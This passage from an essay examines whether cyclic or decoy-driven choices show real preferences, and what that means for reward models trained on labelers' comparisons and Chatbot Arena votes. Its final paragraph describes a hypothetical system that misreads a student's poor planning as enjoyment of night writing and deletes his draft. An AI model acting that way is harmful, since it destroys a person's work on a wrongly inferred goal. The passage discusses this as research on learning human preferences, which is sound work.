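Every bet gives equal chances of $0, $10 and $20, so a chooser who cared only about her winnings would be indifferent between them. Suppose, however, that missing out on $10 causes her one unit of regret and missing out on $20 causes four.

- A against B: choosing A misses $10 on red and on white, for two units. Choosing B misses $20 on blue, for four. She picks A.
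- B against C: choosing B misses $10 on red and on blue. Choosing C misses $20 on white. She picks B.
- C against A: choosing C misses $10 on white and on blue. Choosing A misses $20 on red. She picks C.

She isn't confused about the odds or the prizes, and would choose the same way however long she thought about it. The cycle does depend on her learning what the rejected bet would have paid, because otherwise she would have nothing to regret.

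The same arithmetic applies to a labeler comparing two answers if we replace the colours with accuracy, clarity and brevity, and treat the payoffs as ratings. She would choose in a cycle if she measures each answer's weaknesses against the rival answer and thinks one serious weakness is worse than two slight ones. If she measured them against a fixed standard, each answer would have its own score and the three would tie. A gambler has a reason to use the rival as her standard, because it hurts to see what she missed, but it is less clear why a labeler should.

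### Whether "better than" can be cyclic

Regret is a fact about the chooser. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued for something bolder, that "better than" itself may be intransitive. If so, someone who chose in a cycle might be judging correctly, and any set of scores would misdescribe what is good. A typical argument uses pains of different intensity and length:

1. A pain is better than a slightly milder pain that lasts many times as long.
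2. A series of such steps leads from a year of agony to a mild headache that lasts for an immense time.
3. The headache, however long, is better than the year of agony.

If "better than" were transitive, the first two claims would make the year of agony better than the headache, which contradicts the third. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are similar in intensity, the longer one is worse, but no headache, however long, is as bad as a year of agony.

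Each claim is plausible, but so is transitivity, and they can't all be true. Broome gives transitivity the same status as a law of logic. On his view "better" works like "taller", so anyone who accepts all three claims has made a mistake. Critics can reject the first claim at some point along the series, or reject the third, arguing that nobody can imagine an immense length of time well enough to judge it.

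Ordinary labels can show a similar pattern that doesn't reflect the labeler's values. Suppose a labeler goes by style when two answers are close in accuracy, and by accuracy when the gap is large. If each of three answers is slightly less accurate and better written than the last, she will prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third if those two are far enough apart in accuracy. She probably wouldn't claim that small inaccuracies don't matter, but she finds it easier to ignore them, so limited attention explains her choices better than her values do. In the pains example, by contrast, the chooser fully considers the headache's length and judges that it can't outweigh the agony.

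### When each pair suggests a different standard

Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) defend some intransitive choices as rational responses to information. Suppose a shopper compares, two at a time, headphones that cost $10, $20 and $30 and are rated 1, 2 and 3 on an unfamiliar scale. In each comparison, she takes the lower rating as typical of poor headphones and the higher rating as typical of good ones, and she would pay up to $15 extra for good ones. She therefore picks the $30 headphones over the $20 ones, and the $20 ones over the $10 ones. But she picks the $10 ones over the $30 ones, because the $20 difference is more than she would pay.

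An experiment by Sher and McKenzie (2014) shows that people draw inferences like this, though it tested joint and separate evaluations, not choice cycles. One job applicant had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language, and another had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered the second applicant more money, while people who saw only one offered the first more. The researchers asked these participants how much experience was typical, then gave their estimates to new participants who each judged a single applicant. The salaries the new participants offered showed the same reversal.

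This is a good defence of the shopper's rationality but a poor reason to treat her cycle as a value, because what she wants doesn't change between comparisons. If she learned that ratings run from 1 to 3, one extra point would be worth $7.50 to her, and she would choose the cheaper headphones every time. Müller-Trede and colleagues' account also assumes that people remember earlier menus imperfectly, since a shopper who remembered all three ratings would stop judging each pair only against itself. A developer who suspects this kind of cycle should tell labelers what typical answers look like.

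### The money pump

The traditional argument against cyclic preferences is that a dealer can exploit them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a dollar for each swap to the option they prefer, and starts with A. The dealer can swap their A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves them with A again and three dollars less.

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays $1 to swap A for C.
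2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $1 to swap C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $1 to swap B for A.

She now has what she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can begin again.

She might protect herself by looking ahead. Suppose that refusing a swap ends the dealing. She knows she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 less. She would rather refuse the second swap and keep C, having paid only $1 for something she wanted more than A.

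Looking ahead doesn't protect her from every dealer. In a version that Johan Gustafsson defends in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), she can take A for $1 or move on. If she moves on, she can take B for nothing or move on again, and then she can take A or C for nothing. She would take C at the last stage, so at the middle stage she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start she is therefore choosing between A for $1 and B, and she pays for A, even though she could have had it for nothing by moving on twice.

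She could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to move on twice and take A, but this works only if she then acts against her preference for C over A and turns C down.

Another reply applies to people who have a reason for their cycle. Suppose Maurice starts at home, pays to go mountaineering, then swaps that for Rome. When the dealer offers to send him home, he may notice that accepting would mean staying home after giving up the mountains. If that counts as cowardly, he prefers Rome and refuses. Herb has no such reason to stop. He wants only returns, so every fee is a loss by his own standard.

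A defender of cyclic choices can also accept the losses. A swindler can exploit a generous person too, and that doesn't make generosity a mistake. If Temkin and Rachels are right about "better than", the money pump shows that acting on correct judgements can lose the chooser money. This reply is harder to accept when she completes the cycle, because she has then given up something she wants and got nothing in return.

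A dealer can also use an attraction effect to take money from a chooser. He adds a decoy to the options, charges her to swap the competitor for the target, then removes the decoy and charges her to swap back. To defend both payments, she would have to explain why the decoy's presence mattered to her.

### A bargain between two preferences

*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) suggests modelling a person who is torn as two preferences that bargain with each other. Each preference gives an option one point for each alternative it ranks lower. The option's score is the lower of its two totals, and the option with the highest score is chosen. The bargain therefore favours options that neither preference ranks too low.

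In the running example, one preference is for coverage and the other is for brevity. With only two answers, each preference ranks a different answer first, so both answers score zero and the bargain is a tie. The decoy's coverage lies between that of the two answers. Suppose the brevity preference ranks the target above the decoy because they are equally long and the target is better.

| Answer | Points from coverage | Points from brevity | Score |
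|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Competitor | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Decoy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target now wins. The same rule explains the compromise effect, because a middle option beats at least one option on each ranking, while each extreme comes last on one.

The bargaining model can explain why a decoy moves someone who is torn between the target and the competitor towards the target, but not why it would move someone who clearly preferred the competitor. If she definitely picks the competitor when only those two are offered, both of her preferences must favour it, so it will also outscore the target in every larger menu.

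Whether the bargain expresses a value depends on whether counting ranks is a fair way to settle a conflict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report an example from Luce and Raiffa in which an arbitrator divides benefits between two people and considers how far each falls short of the best she could have had. That concern is sensible and depends on the menu. But the decoy doesn't change either side's best option, which is still the target for coverage and the competitor for brevity, so an arbitrator who looked at shortfalls would ignore it. Under the counting rule, whoever writes the third answer can settle the conflict either way by making that answer slightly worse than the target or slightly worse than the competitor.

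### When the restriction itself matters

People sometimes react to losing an option they weren't going to pick. *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (Boissonnet and Ghersengorin, 2025) starts from Miami's ban on phosphate detergent in the early 1970s. Some residents who hadn't previously preferred phosphate detergent began buying it in neighbouring counties and smuggling it home, in the name of American freedom.

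In the model, the consumer sorts options into types and uses a welfare preference to find the best available option of each type. She then chooses among these using a reaction preference, which can favour an option because a restriction has made it harder to get. Before Miami's ban on phosphate detergent, the best phosphate detergent is sold in Miami, and she picks the phosphate-free brand over it. After the ban, the best one left is in the next county, and she picks it over the phosphate-free brand. Her pairwise choices form a cycle: she picks the distant detergent over the phosphate-free one, the phosphate-free one over the Miami one, and the Miami one over the distant one.

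Someone who drives to the next county for a banned detergent to defend her freedom has a reason that depends on which options are available, much like the dinner guest. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin measure freedom separately from welfare and leave this reaction out of the welfare measure, which can therefore rank the phosphate-free brand above the distant detergent even though she picks the distant one. A developer who used only the welfare measure would ignore the loss of freedom she was protesting. But Miami consumers were also more likely than those in Tampa to praise the detergent's effectiveness. If the ban changed their beliefs about how well it washed, some of the reaction may have been a mistake.

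This account doesn't extend to decoys, although removing a decoy can reverse a choice in the same way. Under the model, a person who switches to the competitor when the decoy is removed must see the competitor as a substitute for the decoy, but the decoy resembles the target, not the competitor. The model also satisfies Expansion, so, like a rational shortlist, it can't produce an attraction effect in which the competitor beats both the target and the decoy in pairwise choices.

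### An ordinary decoy

A labeler who switches to the target when a decoy appears usually can't cite a norm, a protest or a fear of cowardice as her reason. Regret could produce the switch if she added up what she missed from every rejected answer, because the competitor's thin coverage would count against it twice, once in comparison with the target and once with the decoy. But she could only have picked one answer, so she missed that coverage only once. If she compares her pick with the best available coverage and the best available brevity, the decoy makes no difference. Temkin's explanation helps only if the decoy makes coverage matter more between the target and the competitor, and a worse version of the target doesn't seem to do that.

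A norm could still be influencing choices without anyone having noticed it. Suppose the labeler avoids picking the single longest answer because doing so looks like rewarding padding. When the target is the longer of two answers, she rejects it. When a decoy of the same length is added, the target is no longer the single longest, so she can pick it. This has the same structure as the last apple example. It would also help explain why Huber and colleagues' most effective decoys were worse than the target on its weak dimension. Some buyers may refuse whichever option is worst on that dimension, and adding such a decoy means the target no longer is.

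A developer can test whether a labeler avoids the longest answer on principle by replacing the decoy with a different answer that is as long as the target and no worse overall. If she does, the target should become acceptable to her again, even if she chooses the new answer. If only inferior answers make the target more attractive, length isn't her concern, and "the target when the decoy is present" describes her values no better than "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" does.

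## Whether the inconsistency exceeds random error

Limited attention, missing rationales and menu-dependent values are worth invoking as explanations only if people choose less consistently than random error alone would make them. Repeating each choice and taking the majority result removes much of the noise, but cycles can still arise by chance. Someone who is indifferent between five options and chooses by coin toss will show at least one majority cycle 88% of the time, ignoring ties.

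### Tversky's gambles

In his 1969 experiments, Tversky designed gambles to produce cycles. The gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4, with each step cutting the prize by 25 cents and raising the chance of winning by 1 in 24. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to take the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, which would complete a cycle.

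Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and Tversky continued with the eight who seemed inclined to choose in cycles. They made each of the ten pairwise choices 20 times. He also ran a version with hypothetical job applicants. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports that almost all his participants had at least one majority cycle, but that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, allowing for noise, only one participant departed significantly from transitivity.

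The two results are compatible because a majority in 20 choices can be weak evidence of a preference. Someone choosing at random between A and B would pick A at least 12 times out of 20 in 25% of cases. Tversky's results also can't show how common cycles are, because he selected his participants. In later experiments, hundreds of people chose among the same gambles, and very few repeated an intransitive pattern.

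### Why many of the data fit transitive rankings

Regenwetter and Dana, with Clintin Davis-Stober, reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They also ran their own experiment, in which 18 people made each choice 20 times. They tested whether the three choice probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2, the limit for any mixture of rankings. They used this test instead of looking for majority cycles because a mixture of rankings can produce those too. Most of the data were within the limit.

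*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to five items, with each choice repeated 15 times. It notes that, for up to five options, choices fit a mixture of rankings if and only if every three options satisfy the inequality. As the title suggests, someone's choices can be unusually changeable without being cyclic.

Passing the test is weaker evidence for transitivity than it may seem. Suppose a person has a real 70% cycle, so her probabilities add up to 2.10. With 20 repetitions of each choice, the observed total has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the 0.10 by which her true total exceeds the limit of 2. She would have to make each choice about 400 times for a test with a 5% false alarm rate to have an 80% chance of detecting her cycle. Regenwetter and Dana hold that a claim of intransitivity needs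 evidence beyond reasonable doubt. With only 20 repetitions, that standard will usually favour transitivity whether or not it is true.

Exceeding 2 doesn't prove a cyclic preference either, since uneven errors around one fixed ranking can have the same effect. Analysts have therefore fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the fits, but the result depends on which models they include. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose among five lotteries much like Tversky's. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reclassified those participants in a 2015 commentary. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, models that allow cycles best fitted seven participants, a fixed ranking with errors best fitted eight, and a mixture of rankings best fitted six.

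Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task using a model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in probability. Depending on its settings, the model predicts either a ranking or a cycle. It fitted most people's choices well and predicted majority cycles for many of them. In the Kalenscher data, a version that allowed majority cycles fitted 14 of the 30 participants well, twice as many as in the earlier classification.

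The best case for cycles from choices alone may come from lotteries built like nontransitive dice. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Suppose three lotteries, A, B and C, each pay $5 on average, but A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found such cycles in 2018 using lotteries based on this idea. Birnbaum then reanalysed their data with a model that allows for both changing preferences and errors. Most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but 7 of 22 showed evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

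### How response times can reveal a preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to avoid choosing a particular model of noise. Psychologists have documented for more than a century that people decide more slowly, and make more errors, when two options are close in value. If cycles came from errors, we would expect at least one choice in each cycle to be slow.

In their model, a person feels a momentary strength of preference each time she chooses. If it is positive she picks A, if it is negative she picks B, and its size determines how fast she chooses. Her underlying preference is the average of these momentary strengths, because the noise in them averages to zero.

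This average can conflict with the majority of her choices. Suppose she leans slightly towards B, with a strength of 1, on 60% of occasions, and strongly towards A, with a strength of 2, on the other 40%. She usually picks B, but the average favours A by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Her response times would reflect this, because she would be faster when choosing A.

The test asks whether A leads at every possible deadline. Let $p_A$ be the share of choices that go to A, and $F_A(t)$ the share of those choices that she makes within $t$ seconds. Her choices reveal a preference for A if

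$$p_A F_A(t) \ge p_B F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and the preference is strict if A is strictly ahead at some deadline. In this invented example, two people each pick A 12 times out of 20:

| Choices made within | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A 4, B 1 | A 1, B 4 |
| 2 seconds | A 9, B 4 | A 6, B 7 |
| 4 seconds | A 12, B 8 | A 12, B 8 |

If A also leads at the deadlines in between, Ann's choices reveal a preference for A. Beth's result is inconclusive because her fastest choices favour B.

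The proof uses the link between speed and strength. Choosing A within a given deadline means that the momentary strength $V$ was above some level $s$, and choosing B within the same deadline means that it was below $-s$. The average of $V$ is

$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(V>s) - P(V<-s)\big]\,ds.$$

If A leads at every deadline, the bracket is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

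Under these assumptions, a changing ranking can't produce a revealed cycle. If each momentary strength is the difference between two options' scores, the average strength is the difference between their average scores, and such differences can't form a cycle however much the scores vary. In the population, Condorcet's mixture of three rankings would therefore fail the response-time test on at least one pair, even though its majority choices form a cycle.

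### What survives in the two datasets

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to the Kalenscher data and to a 2015 dataset by Davis-Stober and colleagues. In both experiments, people chose repeatedly between lotteries for real money.

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Possible cycles that appeared as majority cycles | 20.8% | 15.4% |
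| Majority cycles in which the test revealed every preference | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Cyclic share of all cases in which the test revealed every preference | 19.2% | 13.8% |

These are averages across people, and individuals varied widely. In the Kalenscher data, the share in the last row ranged from zero to 50%. The majority cycles that didn't survive are inconclusive, so some may reflect real preferences too.

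One participant in the Kalenscher data had a surviving cycle. The participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, but chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. The participant usually gave up $25 of the prize for a 3-point better chance of winning, but usually refused to give up $50 for a 6-point better chance. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one Tversky had in mind. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the most frequent cycles have this general form, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the combined trade-off.

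They call their evidence conclusive, but the theorem is about the true distributions of choices and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. They smooth the observed times and check whether one option stays ahead throughout, without allowing for sampling error. Suppose someone clearly prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, and her response time doesn't depend on which of those two she picks. In 20 choices between A and C, C will get the majority about as often as A. When it does, that majority will pass the test about 39% of the time, if we use the raw counts, and complete a false cycle. This is close to the survival rate in the Kalenscher data, so that rate can't by itself rule out chance.

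A simpler check, based on response times, gives more evidence that the cycles exceed random error. Choices between options a person values about equally should be slow, but in 90% of the majority cycles in the Kalenscher data, every choice was fast by the participant's own standard. In the Davis-Stober data, the figure was 54%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found no significant difference in the rate of revealed cycles between the first and second halves of sessions, or between sessions with and without a time limit, so fatigue and haste are unlikely explanations.

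The method also assumes that noise has no systematic direction. If attractive formatting reliably and quickly draws a labeler to one answer, the test will count the attraction as part of her preference. A revealed cycle is therefore evidence against random error, but it could still come from limited attention.

### Splitting votes into scores and cycles

We can learn little from the lottery experiments about how often people choose in cycles between AI answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses votes between AI models on Chatbot Arena to measure how much of the voting pattern could not come from any set of scores.

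The method splits the log odds for each pair into a difference between two scores and a cyclic remainder. Take the transitive example from earlier, in which a person picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the split is:

| Choice | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
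| B over C | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |
| Sum | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |

The score part must add up to zero around the loop, so the remainder adds up to the whole 1.29, spread evenly over the three pairs. Squaring the entries in each column and adding them up gives 0.55 for the cyclic part and 1.60 for the log odds, so 35% of the pattern is cyclic, even though the majorities follow a ranking. For the 70% cycle, the share would be 100%.

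With more options, the method finds the scores by weighted least squares, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* shows that the split is unique when the model covers every pair. According to the paper, a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses doesn't exactly recover the score part, because it matches probabilities rather than log odds. The fitted scores therefore leave out the cycles but can still be distorted by them.

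The Arena dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. The analysis drops ties, which are 31% of the votes, and keeps pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share is 4.2%.

Sampling noise produces some cycles even when every model has one true score. In 2,000 simulations of the votes that treat the best Bradley–Terry fit as the truth, the cyclic share averages 2.5%, compared with 4.2% in the real votes. Only 0.8% of the simulations match or exceed the real share (p = 0.008). Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the full 4.2%, although on average it would produce more than half of it. The evidence comes from the total, since no single three-way cycle stands out.

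The result depends partly on how the analysis treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Counting ties this way pulls every pair towards an even split, which may hide a real pattern. But a tie is still an answer, and dropping nearly a third of the answers also needs justification.

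Using one score per model reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, by 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for sampling noise. For comparison, predicting 50% when the true figure is 52% loses about 0.0012 bits. A developer who only wants to predict votes between these models could reasonably ignore the cycles.

Pooling votes across people or across prompts could also produce these cycles. Suppose three AI models rank A, B, C at coding, B, C, A at poetry and C, A, B at arithmetic. If voters ask for each equally often, A will beat B, B will beat C and C will beat A in most votes, even though everyone agrees on how to rank the answers to every prompt. A reward model could represent all of those votes because it scores each answer to each prompt separately. The Arena result is therefore evidence against giving each AI model a single score, which is a stronger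 assumption than reward models make.

A direct test would have one labeler compare the same three answers to a prompt many times while the platform recorded her response times. She would probably remember the answers and repeat her earlier choices, which would make her look more consistent than she is. Experimenters can reduce this problem by mixing in other comparisons, as Kalenscher and colleagues did with 240 filler lotteries.

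### Whether attraction effects replicate

Pooling data across people is much less of a problem for attraction effects. If adding a decoy to the menu makes no individual more likely to pick the target, the average across people can't rise either. So when people are randomly assigned to menus and the target's share rises by more than chance would explain, at least some people must violate regularity, the condition in random utility models that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Researchers disagree about how often the effect occurs outside the kind of experiment that Huber and colleagues ran.

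Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect depends on an artificial presentation. They found the effect when they described each product with numbers, as Huber and colleagues had done. It generally disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products, even when only one attribute was presented this way. In the same journal issue, Yang and Lynn reported about 90 attempts to produce the effect with a range of products and descriptions, of which only a small minority succeeded.

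Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that the effect occurs only when people notice that the target beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. If the decoy's inferiority is hard to see in a photograph, it isn't surprising that the decoy doesn't help the target. Itamar Simonson made a similar objection to the failed replications. These conditions are reasonable and follow from most explanations of the effect, but they narrow the claim, since many real menus won't meet them.

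In *The Elusiveness of Context Effects in Decision Making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They concluded that the attraction effect can disappear or reverse depending on how the options are arranged, how concretely their attributes are presented and how long people deliberate. In a reversal, the decoy makes the target less popular, perhaps because people see the two as a bad pair. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if the decoy pushes some people towards the target and others away from it.

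A labeler comparing AI answers has to judge coverage and clarity from the text instead of reading a number for each, which is closer to the presentations that made the attraction effect disappear. But a system can easily produce two almost identical answers, one of which has a mistake that makes it obviously worse. If attraction effects occur in rankings of AI outputs, they are most likely to appear with near-duplicates like these.

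## Whether choice data can tell the explanations apart

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a developer can't infer what a labeler wants from her choices alone, even if the developer has ruled out chance and knows exactly what she would pick from every possible menu. The developer must also assume something about how the labeler gets from what she wants to what she picks.

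### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward and a planner. The reward gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns that reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. We see only the behaviour. A planner and reward are compatible with that behaviour if together they produce it.

Every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. This holds even if we know what the person does in every situation, so more observation can't rule out any reward.

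In the attraction effect, each menu is a situation. Someone picks the competitor when it is offered with the target, and picks the target once the decoy joins them. At least three pairs produce these choices:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| She always picks the option with the highest reward. | 1 for whichever option she picks from that menu, 0 for the others |
| She always picks the option with the lowest reward. | −1 for whichever option she picks from that menu, 0 for the others |
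| She makes the same picks whatever the rewards are. | 0 for everything |

All three make the same predictions, but an AI system trained on the first reward would give her what she picks, while one trained on the second would avoid it. A system trained on the third would have no goal. The perfect optimiser is also an extreme case of menu-dependent value, in which every choice is right just because she made it.

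A standard reward model can't represent the first two rewards, because it scores each answer independently of the rest of the menu. Even with this restriction, choices alone can't determine the reward. If we reverse the signs of any set of Bradley–Terry scores and assume that people tend to pick the answer with the lower score, the reversed model fits every dataset exactly as well as the original. Developers rule it out by assuming that people tend to pick what they value more, which is very reasonable, but no number of choices could confirm it.

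### Why simplicity doesn't help

Someone who minimises the opposite of what she wants sounds contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair is enough to work out the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
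2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three pairs above. For example, the perfect optimiser needs only "reward 1 for the action this program outputs and 0 otherwise, then pick the highest".
3. The three pairs are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.

A person who imperfectly pursues a reward behaves the same as one who imperfectly avoids its negative. The second description differs from the true pair of reward and decision procedure only by two minus signs, so it is almost exactly as long to write down.

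Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true pair is considerably longer than the contrived ones. A full description of a realistic planner would have to include the strength of every bias and how that strength varies between goods. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

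They call this part a conjecture, and it is the easiest part to doubt. The shortest description of a planet's path uses laws of motion and a starting position, and the shortest description of a person's behaviour may likewise use her goals and the way she pursues them. The true pair of goals and method would then have one of the shortest descriptions, but the descriptions of the contrived pairs would be only slightly longer. A difference of a few bits is not a good reason to reject the contrived pairs, because it depends on the programming language, and someone who picks a language because it makes the right answer shorter must already know the right answer.

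### Normative assumptions

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, telling the explanations apart requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The assumptions don't have to be elaborate, as stated in the title of a follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*.

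Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help, but interpreting it also requires an assumption. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident play that his cards are better. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her reasoning like a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But we would have to know which part of her reasoning represented "my chance of winning". Similarly, a developer who uses response times has to assume that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.

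### The same four choices under different assumptions

Each reading of an inconsistent choice comes with its own normative assumption. To compare them, suppose that a labeler makes these definite picks:

- the competitor from {target, competitor}
- the target from {target, competitor, decoy}
- the target from {target, decoy}
- the competitor from {competitor, decoy}

| Assumed source of the inconsistency | Target against competitor | Place of the decoy |
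|---|---|---|
| Error around one ranking | Near tie | Last |
| A preference limited by what she can justify | Competitor is better | Open, or last if she has as few constraints as possible |
| Options she doesn't notice | Open | Below the target |
| Learning from the menu | Target is probably better | Below the target |
| Values that depend on the menu | Competitor is better in the pair, target among the three | Never the best |

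**Error.** The ranking competitor–target–decoy conflicts only with her pick from the full menu. The ranking target–competitor–decoy conflicts only with her pick from the first pair. Each conflict takes one swap to fix, so the two rankings tie if she sees every menu equally often. Softmax gives the same result. Let *t*, *c* and *d* be $e$ raised to the scores of the target, competitor and decoy. The probability of her four picks is

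$$\frac{c}{t+c}\cdot\frac{t}{t+c+d}\cdot\frac{t}{t+d}\cdot\frac{c}{c+d}$$

Swapping *t* and *c* leaves this unchanged, so the best fit gives them the same score. This reading is possible only if the picks might be one-offs, because random error can't produce a reliable attraction effect.

Under the justification explanation, her choice of the target from the full menu shows that she could also have justified choosing it from the pair. Her choice of the competitor from the pair therefore reveals that she prefers the competitor.

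Removing the decoy from the full menu changes her pick. If attention explains the change, we can infer only that she prefers the target to the decoy. She could rank the competitor first, second or last.

Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that someone who sensibly chooses which options to examine will satisfy their attention rule, unless she learns something from the menu itself.

We can work out what an observer should conclude by using the earlier example, in which a labeler gets a hint half the time, 70% of hints are right, and she otherwise guesses. Suppose that she gets a fresh hint for each choice and always sees that the target beats the decoy. The three rankings that fit this were equally likely beforehand, and they give her other picks these probabilities:

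| True ranking, best first | Competitor over target | Competitor over decoy | Target from all three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, competitor, decoy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.204 |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.136 |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.234 |

The target is better than the competitor in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.340, compared with 0.234 for the competitor being better. This gives the target a 59% chance of being the better answer, which is weak evidence and depends on where the decoy came from. If an experimenter wrote the decoy to be just below the target, the competitor can't rank between them, so the first row is ruled out and the competitor has a 63% chance of being better.

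If an option's value depends on the menu, both choices can be correct. But this explanation can fit any pattern of choices, so it is informative only if the person choosing has a reason for choosing differently from different menus.

### When the theories disagree about a cycle

Suppose someone picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, and picks *y* when she can choose from all three. The example of the film and the companion fits this pattern, where *x* is watching film 1 alone, *y* is watching film 2 alone, and *z* is watching film 1 with the companion.

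- If the limit is what she can justify, she prefers *x* to *y*, because she could have justified *y* when she picked *x* over it.
- If the limit is what she notices, she prefers *y* to *z*, because removing *z* from the full menu changes her pick from *y* to *x*.

Each theory leaves three possible rankings, and only *x*, *y*, *z* is possible under both. Adopting it for that reason would be a mistake, because the inference that *x* beats *y* holds only if justification limits her choices. If attention limits them instead, *x* could be her least favourite.

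Further evidence doesn't necessarily make the theories agree. If we learn that she could have justified joining the companion when the alternative was film 2, rationalisation theory implies that she wants to avoid the companion. The matching assumption under limited attention is that she noticed the companion option in that menu. Cherepanov and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't support the same conclusion. It shows only that she prefers *y* to *z*, which we had already inferred.

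The theories sometimes contradict each other. When Schelling bought neither encyclopedia, the justification rule implies that buying nothing was his least preferred option, while the attention rule implies that it was his favourite, because removing either encyclopedia would have changed his choice. We can reject the attention rule's account because it requires that he failed to notice he could leave without buying a book, but that is a judgement about Schelling that we can't derive from his choices.

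Choices from menus of four or more options can eliminate some explanations. For example, rationalisation theory can't explain choices that violate Weak WARP, while a theory in which the chooser switches between two rankings can explain some of them. But many of the remaining explanations will still explain some of the same choices. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of limited attention, with suitable restrictions on what the chooser notices.

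Consistent choices are no more informative. Cherepanov and colleagues point out that if someone never contradicts herself, her constraints might determine every choice, and her preference could be any ranking. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward. A developer who trusts consistent labels as evidence of preference is assuming that the labeler considered every option and was free to pick any of them.

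### Learning the biases from data

A machine-learning system may be able to learn the ways that people go wrong, even if nobody can list them all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at this. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that attributed this to impatience instead of poor planning might infer that he enjoys writing at night, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

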